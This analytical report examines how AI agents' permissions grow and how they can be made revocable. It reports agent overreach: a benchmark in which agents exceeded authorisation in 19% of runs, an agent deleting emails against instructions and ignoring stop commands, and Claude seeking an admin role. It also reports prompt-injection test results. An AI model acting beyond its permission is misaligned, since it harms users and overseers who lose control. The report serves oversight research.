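Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could make an agent do something harmful, and published results that favour its own product. In July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automated review, while about 42 of 720 succeeded against Codex with its equivalent. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded less than 0.1 percent of the time even with permission checks off, so the gap is probably due more to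 the models than to automated review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

### Agents outside coding

Agents for other kinds of work had less uniform permissions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. One was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office tasks. Like the Claude chatbot and Codex, it asked the user for approval by default but also appeared to use some automated review.

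ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, when connected to outside services, was stricter. It asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or to approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a web browser on a remote computer, they found no way to set permissions for the browser.

The same company sold both modes at the same time, so agents were not all moving in the same direction. Michael and Roesner conclude that users often had to choose between constant prompts and automated decisions they could neither inspect nor control. Their study covers a single point in time, so it can't show how permissions had changed.

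Anthropic's October announcement extended automated review as the default to "most Claude apps". Anthropic did not list the apps, but they probably include Cowork. It said it had used its earlier tests to improve the feature across all its products, but the figures it published apply only to Claude Code. Anthropic has not published evidence about agents that handle email, calendars or documents to compare with New York's night-time speed records.

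Results from coding may not apply to that work. Programmers can test code before they use it and often restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take considerable effort, as Anthropic acknowledged in February, and a company can't take back an email once a customer has read it.

In the February study's sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73 percent figure is probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and the irreversible share may rise as agents take on more work in other fields.

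### What organisations report

Surveys suggest that companies have also widened agents' permissions. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 people responsible for IT and security. Seventy percent said their organisations now let AI make decisions or take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent took.

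The survey's respondents came from ten markets, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*. Illumio, a security company that specializes in containing breaches, sponsored the survey. It benefits if companies worry that their agents have too much access, so the survey is weaker evidence than a count of actual permissions would be.

The 70 percent figure is also easy to exaggerate, because a company that lets an agent reset passwords counts the same as one that lets it move money. When asked about specific powers, far fewer respondents were willing to grant them. According to Lagonsin, 29 percent were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised, and 26 percent with it granting or revoking access. Most of the newly delegated decisions were probably less serious than these. The question also covered only decisions handed to AI, so an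 organisation that had taken other decisions back would still be among the 70 percent.

Respondents were less confident when questions about auditing were more specific. Zorz reports that 84 percent claimed to have visibility into how AI used their data and systems, but 49 percent could audit every action. And 62 percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

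Most respondents also thought that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter named an explicit list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, said that such a list is hard to write for a new agent and may disrupt the work that made it useful. He said companies therefore plan to tighten permissions once they understand the agent better, but rarely reach that point.

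If Nandakumara is right, some agents start with broad access that nobody reduces, unlike New York's cameras, whose use was narrow at first. These agents' permissions can remain excessive without growing. A survey for another security company, Cequence, is consistent with this. It found that 94 percent of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33 percent limited agents to the access their tasks required. The other two thirds relied on broad standing permissions, which some rarely or never reviewed.

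*40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a third survey, by Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security products. Its 40 percent figure is fairly close to Illumio's 51 percent who could not audit everything. The agreement makes it more believable that many companies lack adequate records, even though all three sponsors would profit from fixing the problem. Without those records, a company can't tell whether an agent has used its wider permissions well, and has little evidence for deciding whether to extend or revoke them.

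## How far the record predicts what will happen to agents

Many agencies that expanded enforcement systems had poor records of their own mistakes, like companies that can't audit their agents. If this similarity matters, the history of those systems should yield a prediction about agents that is specific enough to test.

The prediction is that once people have accepted an agent, its permissions will grow along several of the six axes, and faster than evidence accumulates about each new permission. People will seldom withdraw a permission unless someone who can cut the agent's authority notices an error.

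### How the prediction has done so far

Agents' permissions have grown, but the good data is mainly about human review, which weakened in both Claude Code and Codex. Permissions also last longer, since many users tell the agent not to ask again. There is less evidence on the other axes. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announces that the company is combining its office agent with its ordinary chatbot on two paid plans, so people who subscribed to chat now also have an agent. Anthropic also reports that the share of projects with coding agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Much of that increase is probably from projects adopting their first agent, which is a new grant of permission rather than an expansion of an existing one.

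Some changes instead reduced agents' autonomy. Claude Code's longest stretches of unsupervised work became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled within weeks and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Anthropic also added a new limit to automated review, designing it never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. To do that, a user has to leave automated review or run the command personally.

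The prediction about evidence has a mixed record. Anthropic tested automated review on coding before making it the default there in August, which counts against the prediction. But extending the default to most of its apps in October supports the prediction, because Anthropic's published figures covered only coding.

Amazon is the best-known case of withdrawal. Its retail website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" tied to AI-assisted changes. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon planned to make more senior engineers sign off on such changes. Amazon disputed the reported rule (Tech Brew, 2026) and said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. If the reports are right, Amazon tightened human review after a failure that millions of customers had noticed, which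 fits the prediction.

Other withdrawals of authority fit the prediction less well. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) cites banking and industry sources who said banks were restricting their own agents to stop them from going rogue. Restrictions prompted by concern count against the prediction, unless a visible failure elsewhere caused the concern. Claude Code also withdraws some authority automatically. The agent goes back to asking for approval if automated review blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

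### What agents share with enforcement systems

Adding another use takes almost no effort with either enforcement systems or AI agents. A police officer types a different reason into a search box, and a programmer clicks to allow a whole class of commands. Human attention also fades. Nobody read the reasons officers gave for plate searches, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

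Changing a default can affect many people at once. Flock's national search expanded the capabilities of thousands of police forces without a new vote in each town, and a new default in Claude Code changed the permissions of everyone on the affected plans who had not chosen a setting. Errors also go uncounted, especially when they do no immediate harm.

### What is different about agents

Users usually grant an agent its permissions and can revoke them. In Claude Code, users can change the permission mode mid-session, and Anthropic states that a rule forbidding an action applies in every mode, even the one that skips permission checks. By contrast, drivers can't switch off a speed camera, and people with Robodebt debts waited years for the scheme to end. A harmful permission should therefore end sooner when the person it harms also controls it. But the user first has to notice the harm, and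 companies that plan to tighten an agent's permissions later often don't do it.

Competition between vendors could either widen agents' permissions or limit them. A vendor can win customers with an agent that works for hours without interrupting them, or with one that resists attacks better than rival agents do. Anthropic advertised both advantages in the same announcement.

Agents also improve much faster than enforcement systems did. Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled in about four months. Rapid improvement justifies some growth in permissions. It also makes evidence outdated sooner, because a test of one model is weak evidence about the model that replaces it under the same permission.

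An agent can also stop and ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments, but Robodebt's software could not recognise a doubtful case and refer it to an officer.

### Agents that exceed their permission

An agent can do things its user never authorised, whereas a speed camera can't extend its own use to a street the legislature left out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overreach in tests in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill, developed 44 documented cases of overreach into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. For each task, they specified the user's instruction,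 what would count as finishing, and which actions would exceed the instruction. The agent could always finish without overreaching, but nothing prevented it from overreaching. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and otherwise stayed silent.

The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents overreached in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations. In one run, the user asked for a quarterly target that was in the agent's workspace, but the agent searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

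| Comparison | Overreach | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Direct harm from the overreach | Yes: 17.9% | No: 20.8% |
| Source of the pressure to overreach | Malicious instructions: 17.6% | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance. Ordinary circumstances included vague instructions and tempting items just outside the task, so an agent can overreach without an attacker's involvement. Of the overreach observed, 36.6 percent did no direct harm, and a busy user could easily miss that kind.

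The benefit of asking is less certain than the table suggests. Agents may ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easier to see. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far, whereas Claude Code's real users approve 97 percent of prompts.

The researchers built the tasks from known failures, so the 19.2 percent rate doesn't show how often agents overreach in everyday tasks. They also looked only for actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others, and they limited each run to five minutes. Overreach does happen in ordinary work, though. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control, and automated review blocked the attempt.

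In a similar case in February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she had used it on a test inbox for weeks and come to trust it before giving it her real inbox. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

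According to Yue's account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which software condenses earlier text to make room for more. Her weeks of good results came from a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the failure came from that difference in size, which the test could not have revealed. She had the right to revoke the permission at any moment, but for several minutes she had no working way to do it.

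Overreach can also turn into mission creep. Zhang and colleagues begin with a fictional user, Emily, whose agent deletes some promotional emails when she asked only for suggestions. She loses nothing important, and if she finds this convenient and lets the agent delete emails from then on, its permission has grown to cover what it had already done. Danish police similarly collected DNA from burglaries for years before parliament let them register burglars. Nobody has measured how often users respond as Emily might.

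### Agents that make decisions about other people

Most of the evidence so far concerns agents that work for the person who gave them permission, whereas enforcement systems act on someone else. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) distinguishes "power to", the ability to get things done, from "power over", the ability to shape another person's prospects, options or beliefs. A programmer with a coding agent gains the first kind, while an insurer whose agent settles claims also gains power over its customers, even if both agents run on the same model.

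Customers lack most of the protections that users have. They did not grant the permission and can't revoke it, and the insurer chooses the vendor. The customer suffers most of the harm from a mistake, and the insurer may learn of it only if the customer complains. Bank of America's cardholders were in this position when a filter rejected their claims. The enforcement record should therefore be most predictive for agents like the insurer's. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects agents to help administer and enforce the law. An agent that decided benefit cases would be an automated enforcement system.

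There is little data on such agents. In Anthropic's sample of actions by other companies' agents, customer service and finance each made up no more than a few percent.

The two groups overlap. An agent that manages one person's email also writes to other people. Lazar argues that even chatbots have power over their own users, partly because a refusal removes an option. Lazar's measures of power help with such cases: how strongly the power affects someone, how much of their life it covers, and how many people the same holder has power over. An agent that settles small claims for a million customers may have little power over each of them, but it gives the insurer a great deal of power in total.

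### A simple model of the ratchet

A ratchet does not require anyone to be reluctant to withdraw power, as a small model shows. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose someone reviews an agent's permissions at regular intervals. If they have noticed no failure since the last review, they raise its authority by one step with probability *a*. If they have noticed one, they lower it by one step with probability *b*. The agent fails between reviews with probability *f*, and the reviewer notices a share *s* of the failures. The chance of a noticed failure is then *fs*, and the expected change in authority at each review is:

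(1 − *fs*)*a* − *fsb*

Let *a* be 0.5 and *b* be 0.9, so the reviewer is quicker to cut authority after a failure than to extend it when all seems well. Let *f* be 0.4, which is roughly right for an agent that does ten tasks between reviews and has a 5 percent chance of failing each one.

If the reviewer notices 20 percent of failures, the expected change per review is 0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.9 = +0.388, so the agent gains almost four steps in ten reviews. If the reviewer notices 95 percent, the expected change is 0.62 × 0.5 − 0.38 × 0.9 = −0.032, so the agent loses about one step in 31 reviews.

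| Chance of failure between reviews | 20% noticed | 50% noticed | 95% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.472 | +0.430 | +0.367 |
| 40% | +0.388 | +0.220 | −0.032 |
| 100% | +0.220 | −0.200 | −0.830 |

If the reviewer notices only one failure in five, authority keeps growing even when the agent fails before every review. Cutting authority after every noticed failure would reduce the expected growth only from 0.388 to 0.380, while noticing half of the failures would reduce it to 0.220. With these values of *a* and *b*, authority stops growing only when the reviewer notices a failure at about 36 percent of reviews.

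An increase in an agent's authority is not necessarily bad. An agent that rarely fails should gain authority, and in the model it does so even when the reviewer notices nearly every failure.

The model leaves out how serious a failure is. A typing error and a deleted database each lower an agent's authority by one step, although the second might lead a company to remove the agent altogether. The model also assumes a constant detection rate, but a user who stops reading prompts will notice fewer failures. At a 40 percent failure rate, a drop in detection from 95 to 50 percent turns a slight decline in authority into steady growth. The failure rate could also fall as agents improve, or rise as they take on harder work. Authority can also change for reasons unrelated to review, such as when a vendor changes a default setting or a bank acts on a concern.

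### The argument that agents have too little autonomy

Anthropic's February 2026 study argues that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". On this view, agents started with overly cautious settings, and much of the growth in their autonomy since then has corrected for that caution.

Part of the evidence is a comparison with tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In practice, 99.9 percent of Claude Code's turns ended within about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model may do the same work much faster. METR's tests also had no real consequences. Better evidence is that Anthropic's staff intervened less often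 while the agent succeeded more.

The argument is plausible for work that a user can check and undo. It is weaker as a general claim, because an agent that can finish a task may still exceed its permissions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three of the four models completed about 95 percent of tasks, and completion rates did not correlate with overreach across the 24 combinations. How much autonomy an agent can handle also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 50 percent success rate may be enough for a draft that the user will test, but it is far too low for deleting customer records.

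Correction and creep can also happen together. A programmer who approves every harmless file edit by hand is probably too cautious, but if they tire of the prompts and allow every Python command, the new rule may allow too much.

If the growth in permissions is mostly correction, it should slow as permissions approach what agents can safely do, and it should go further for reversible actions than for irreversible ones. Illumio's survey gives this some support, since far more respondents said their organisations had handed new decisions to AI than were comfortable letting it deploy code changes unsupervised.

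### What selection bias does to the inference

Nine of the eleven enforcement systems expanded their coverage, but systems that grow are more likely to attract lawsuits and reporters. In the invented example used earlier to show this bias, a system that grew was 12 times as likely to appear in print as one that didn't. With that bias, we would expect about nine of eleven published systems to have grown even if only about 27 percent of all systems had. (The odds of 9 to 2 are 4.5, and dividing by 12 gives odds of 0.375, or a probability of about 27 percent.) The real bias is unknown, so we can't use this record to estimate the probability that a given agent's permissions will grow.

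The same problem affects the claim that people seldom withdraw authority without a visible failure. A company that narrows an agent's access after a routine review rarely makes the news. Amazon's reported rule became news because of the outages. Yue's deleted emails became news because close to 10 million people viewed her post, according to Fortune (2026). Few users with the same problem would have reached such an audience. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their 44 cases may reflect which failures people share rather than which are common.

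Anthropic's usage data is better in this respect because it includes sessions in which nothing went wrong. But it covers only Anthropic's products, and Anthropic decides what to publish.

The record is more reliable on how enforcement systems expand beyond their original use than on how often they do. BT's filter made it easier for a court to order wider blocking, and that is true no matter how many other filters kept their original use. So it is reasonable to look for the same mechanisms in agents, even without knowing how common they were in enforcement.

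### Observations that would count against the prediction

- **Growth:** The share of coding sessions that run without human approval levels off or falls through 2027, even though agents keep improving and nothing has gone badly wrong.
- **Evidence:** Vendors regularly publish error rates for a new kind of work, such as email or payments, before they widen the default for it.
- **Withdrawal:** Records from a broad sample of companies show that most cuts in agents' permissions followed routine reviews, not incidents.
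- **Detection:** Companies that can audit every action widen permissions just as fast as companies that can't, although their agents fail equally often.
- **Third parties:** Companies correct harmful permissions as quickly when customers bear the errors as when their own staff do.

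## Ways to grant agents authority that can be withdrawn

Companies that plan to tighten an agent's permissions later often never do, so when they grant a permission, they should also arrange how it will end. They can start with the checks that have limited automated enforcement systems. In 2026, researchers and companies proposed several ways to build similar limits into software.

### Limits to set at the start

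Specific bans on using data for other purposes have the best historical record. The equivalent for an agent is permission to use data for one named purpose. For example, an agent that handles refunds needs to read customers' orders and complaints. If the company later wants it to use the complaints for advertising, someone should have to grant a new permission, just as German police would need a new law to use lorry toll records. The system that holds the data should enforce the limit, because California's ban on sharing licence plate records failed where nobody checked the settings.

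End dates have a weaker record, partly because legislators had to choose between renewing a power and losing all of it. A company can avoid that choice by having an expired permission revert to the previous, narrower one. It can also decide in advance what results would justify a renewal.

A cap on an agent's authority needs to cover the total as well as each action. An agent that may pay up to $50 at a time can still lose $49,000 by making 1,000 mistaken payments of $49. New York left a similar gap when it capped the number of camera zones but not the number of cameras.

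Companies should also decide on each axis separately. Bank of America used the same three indicators to deny a claim and to freeze the account, so nobody had to justify the freeze on its own. In a coding agent, one click on "don't ask again" both weakens human review and extends the permission's duration.

Whoever decides whether to renew an agent's authority needs a count of its wrongful actions as well as its successes. If a check of *n* randomly chosen cases finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). Finding no mistakes in 300 cases therefore suggests a rate below 1 percent, while finding none in 30 is compatible with a rate of almost 10 percent.

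### Cutting authority during a task

An agent's permission can become unsuitable long before it expires. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that adjusts the permission as conditions change. The user or company sets a limit on what the agent may do. Within that limit, the agent's authority depends on evidence that is valid and applies to current conditions.

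Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets. If the market crashes, the test results no longer apply, though they are still valid for calm markets. The system can then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or let it only recommend trades. New evidence can restore the agent's authority, but never above the ceiling. A change to the agent itself, such as a new model, can also trigger a reassessment, so that an untested model does not automatically inherit the permissions of the tested one it replaces.

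Withdrawing a permission does little good if actions approved earlier still go ahead. Shajari's system therefore gives the agent's authority a version number, which increases whenever that authority changes. If the agent places an order under version 41 and its trading limit falls while the order is waiting, the version becomes 42. A checkpoint just before the trade then rejects the order, and the agent has to request authorisation again.

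Shajari tested the design only in software, with a simulated broker. The tests show that the program can follow its rules in one field, but not that the rules would prevent losses in a real market. Someone still has to decide which evidence matters and how much authority the agent should lose when it is missing. The system also can't respond to a failure that nobody detects.

Microsoft announced commercial controls of this kind on October 19, 2026, in Abdo's *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026), a company can limit an agent's access to one task and the time needed to finish it. Software continually assesses the agent's activity and can narrow its access during the task. The agent might still be able to read data but not change it, or might need a person's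 approval for a consequential action. At the highest risk levels, the company can isolate or stop the agent.

The agent can never have more authority than the employee it works for. That limit alone would not have prevented the outage caused by Amazon's Kiro agent, because Kiro used access its engineer had. Restricting Kiro to the access its bug fix required might have prevented it.

A month later, the preview of permission controls in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access, was still at an early stage. When Bradley (2026) tried it for *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, many types of resource were unsupported, and the software reported that it was "unable to check" some apps. Bradley expected almost nobody to adopt it in that state.

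### Permissions that users can take back

Many designs give users no clear way to withdraw a permission. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals and five commercial agents, and only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions. Two of the six allowed changes only between sessions, so users could not withdraw a permission during a long task. Two other proposals learned new rules from users' choices but gave users no way to undo them.

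The commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork was an exception when the researchers tried it. They found no way in the app to revoke its access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when reopened.

Users who can set their own limits may not set firm ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions, went beyond those tasks.

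One group of participants approved or refused each action. In another, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The last group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approving every action (34 people) | Automated review (44 people) | Own rules (35 people) |
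|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After a correction for multiple comparisons, they still differed significantly from the group that approved every action, but no longer from automated review.

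Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules decided nothing in advance. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that the agent asked them about, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every action. The AI model also referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them.

Yan's definition of overreach included some actions that users might welcome. For example, 88 percent of the group that saw every action approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the gap remains when that call is excluded, with approval rates of 61 percent for people with their own rules and 32 percent for those who saw every action.

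The study has other weaknesses. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the results can't show why people with rules approved more. The results do show that a rule limits an agent only if it settles the decision. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered.

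### Appeals for people outside the company

A customer harmed by a company's agent can't change the agent's permissions. To appeal, the customer has to know what the agent did and why, and be able to reach a person with the power to reverse it. Bank of America's cardholders often had neither that information nor access to such a person. The company should also use successful appeals to correct the rule behind the mistake. Australia failed to do this with Robodebt for years.

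Sometimes the person harmed doesn't know whose agent it was. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national identity system for agents that was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. Several of the researchers work for the bodies that run the system. Businesses see an agent's identifier but not its owner's name. The police ministry can identify the person behind a coded reference, and a separate state agency knows which agents belong to that reference. A legal authority has to compel both to reveal the owner.

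The arrangement protects owners from the businesses they deal with, but a fraud victim can't find out who is responsible without the authorities' help. Nothing technical stops the state from compelling both agencies for other reasons. The paper warns that tracing meant for serious crime could spread to minor administrative offences, civil disputes or routine surveillance, citing Koops's work on function creep. It recommends an independent oversight body, public statistics, and periodic reviews and sunset clauses for the tracing power. These safeguards, which were not part of the system when the paper appeared, would limit what the state can do to agents' owners but would not restrict the agents themselves.

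The system can also block all of a person's agents at once without revealing who the person is. The block takes effect the next time a service checks an agent's credentials. But He and colleagues had not settled what appeal the owner would have, so an owner blocked by mistake could find it hard to restore their agents' authority.

### A refund agent in three steps

A hypothetical online shop gives an agent access to orders and complaints so that it can draft refunds. The shop later considers letting the agent pay small refunds, and then letting it freeze the accounts of customers it suspects of fraud.

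| Step | New axis | Evidence needed | Expiry date | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting refunds | None, since this is the starting point | Accurate drafts for a sample of old cases | June 30, 2027 | An employee can reject any draft, and the customer service manager can end the permission |
| Paying refunds under $50 | Human review | No mistakes in 300 random drafts | December 31, 2027 | An employee can correct a payment, and the finance manager can stop them all |
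| Freezing accounts | Sanction and purpose | A three-month trial without automatic freezes | March 31, 2028 | Any customer service employee can lift a freeze, and the fraud manager can end the permission |

At the second step, customers get the same refunds as before, but no employee approves each one. The share of drafts that employees accepted is weak evidence for making this change, because employees may have stopped reading the drafts. So the shop has someone decide 300 random cases without seeing the agent's drafts, then compares those decisions with the agent's.

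Suppose a shop lets an agent pay 200 small refunds a day, averaging $30. At a 1 percent error rate, two refunds a day would be wrong, and the shop would lose about $60. If checking each refund takes three minutes, skipping the checks saves ten hours of work a day. The shop also caps the daily total at $8,000. The agent can't refuse a refund and has to pass doubtful cases to an employee, so its mistakes mostly cost the shop money, not the customer.

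Bradley describes an Entra feature that would let a company forbid one agent from both creating an invoice and approving its payment. A similar rule here would require a separate check before the refund agent pays. Ordinary software could confirm that the order exists, the amount is right and nobody has already refunded it.

The third step needs new evidence, because a good record of paying refunds doesn't show that the agent can recognise fraud. During the trial, the agent lists the accounts it would freeze. Investigators examine every one and can freeze those where they find fraud, so the trial delays some freezes but doesn't leave the shop unprotected. The shop decides before the trial how many wrongful freezes it would accept. If 30 of the first 100 accounts the agent lists belong to honest customers, the shop should refuse the permission or grant a narrower one, such as holding only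 the disputed refund.

If the shop does allow freezes, each one ends after 48 hours unless an employee examines the evidence and confirms the freeze. The agent immediately tells the customer the reason for it and how to reach someone outside the fraud team who can lift it. The shop also checks a random sample of freezes that nobody appealed, because most of Michigan's undisputed fraud findings turned out to be wrong.

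If nobody renews the freezing permission by March 31, 2028, the agent goes back to paying small refunds, provided the shop has renewed the refund permission. If the shop replaces the model, the agent goes back to drafting until the new model passes the same tests.

### Objections to limiting grants

Expiring permissions could become another prompt people click through. If a company has 40 agents with ten permissions each, and every permission expires after three months, someone has to make 1,600 renewal decisions a year, more than six per working day. If only each agent's two most consequential permissions expire that often, the number falls to 320, little more than one per working day. The company can also let permissions lapse unless the person renewing them has looked at the latest error count. Such a review should work better than a prompt in the middle of a task, but there is little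 evidence yet on how carefully people would do it.

Limits also block some useful work. Yan built software that sorts an agent's tools by what they do, so that a user's rules can apply. In a test of "never" rules, it missed 14 percent of the tools that the rules should have blocked and stopped 4 percent that they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. A company has to balance these errors, and it should accept more interruptions for deleting records than for drafting a letter.

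In Yan's simulated day, the limits stopped little of the necessary work. About 94 percent of it went ahead when people approved every action, and 97 percent did with automated review. These figures exclude tasks people might never give an agent because supervising it takes too long.

A company that holds back on giving agents authority may also lose business to one that doesn't. This matters little for small refunds, which the cautious company can automate after a fairly cheap test. It matters more for account freezes. A rival that freezes accounts on weak suspicion may lose less money to fraud and charge lower prices, while its mistakes harm honest customers. If all companies had to compensate customers for wrongful freezes, the rival would lose much of that advantage. An order against one company, like the CFPB's against Bank of America, does less because its competitors can carry on as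 before.
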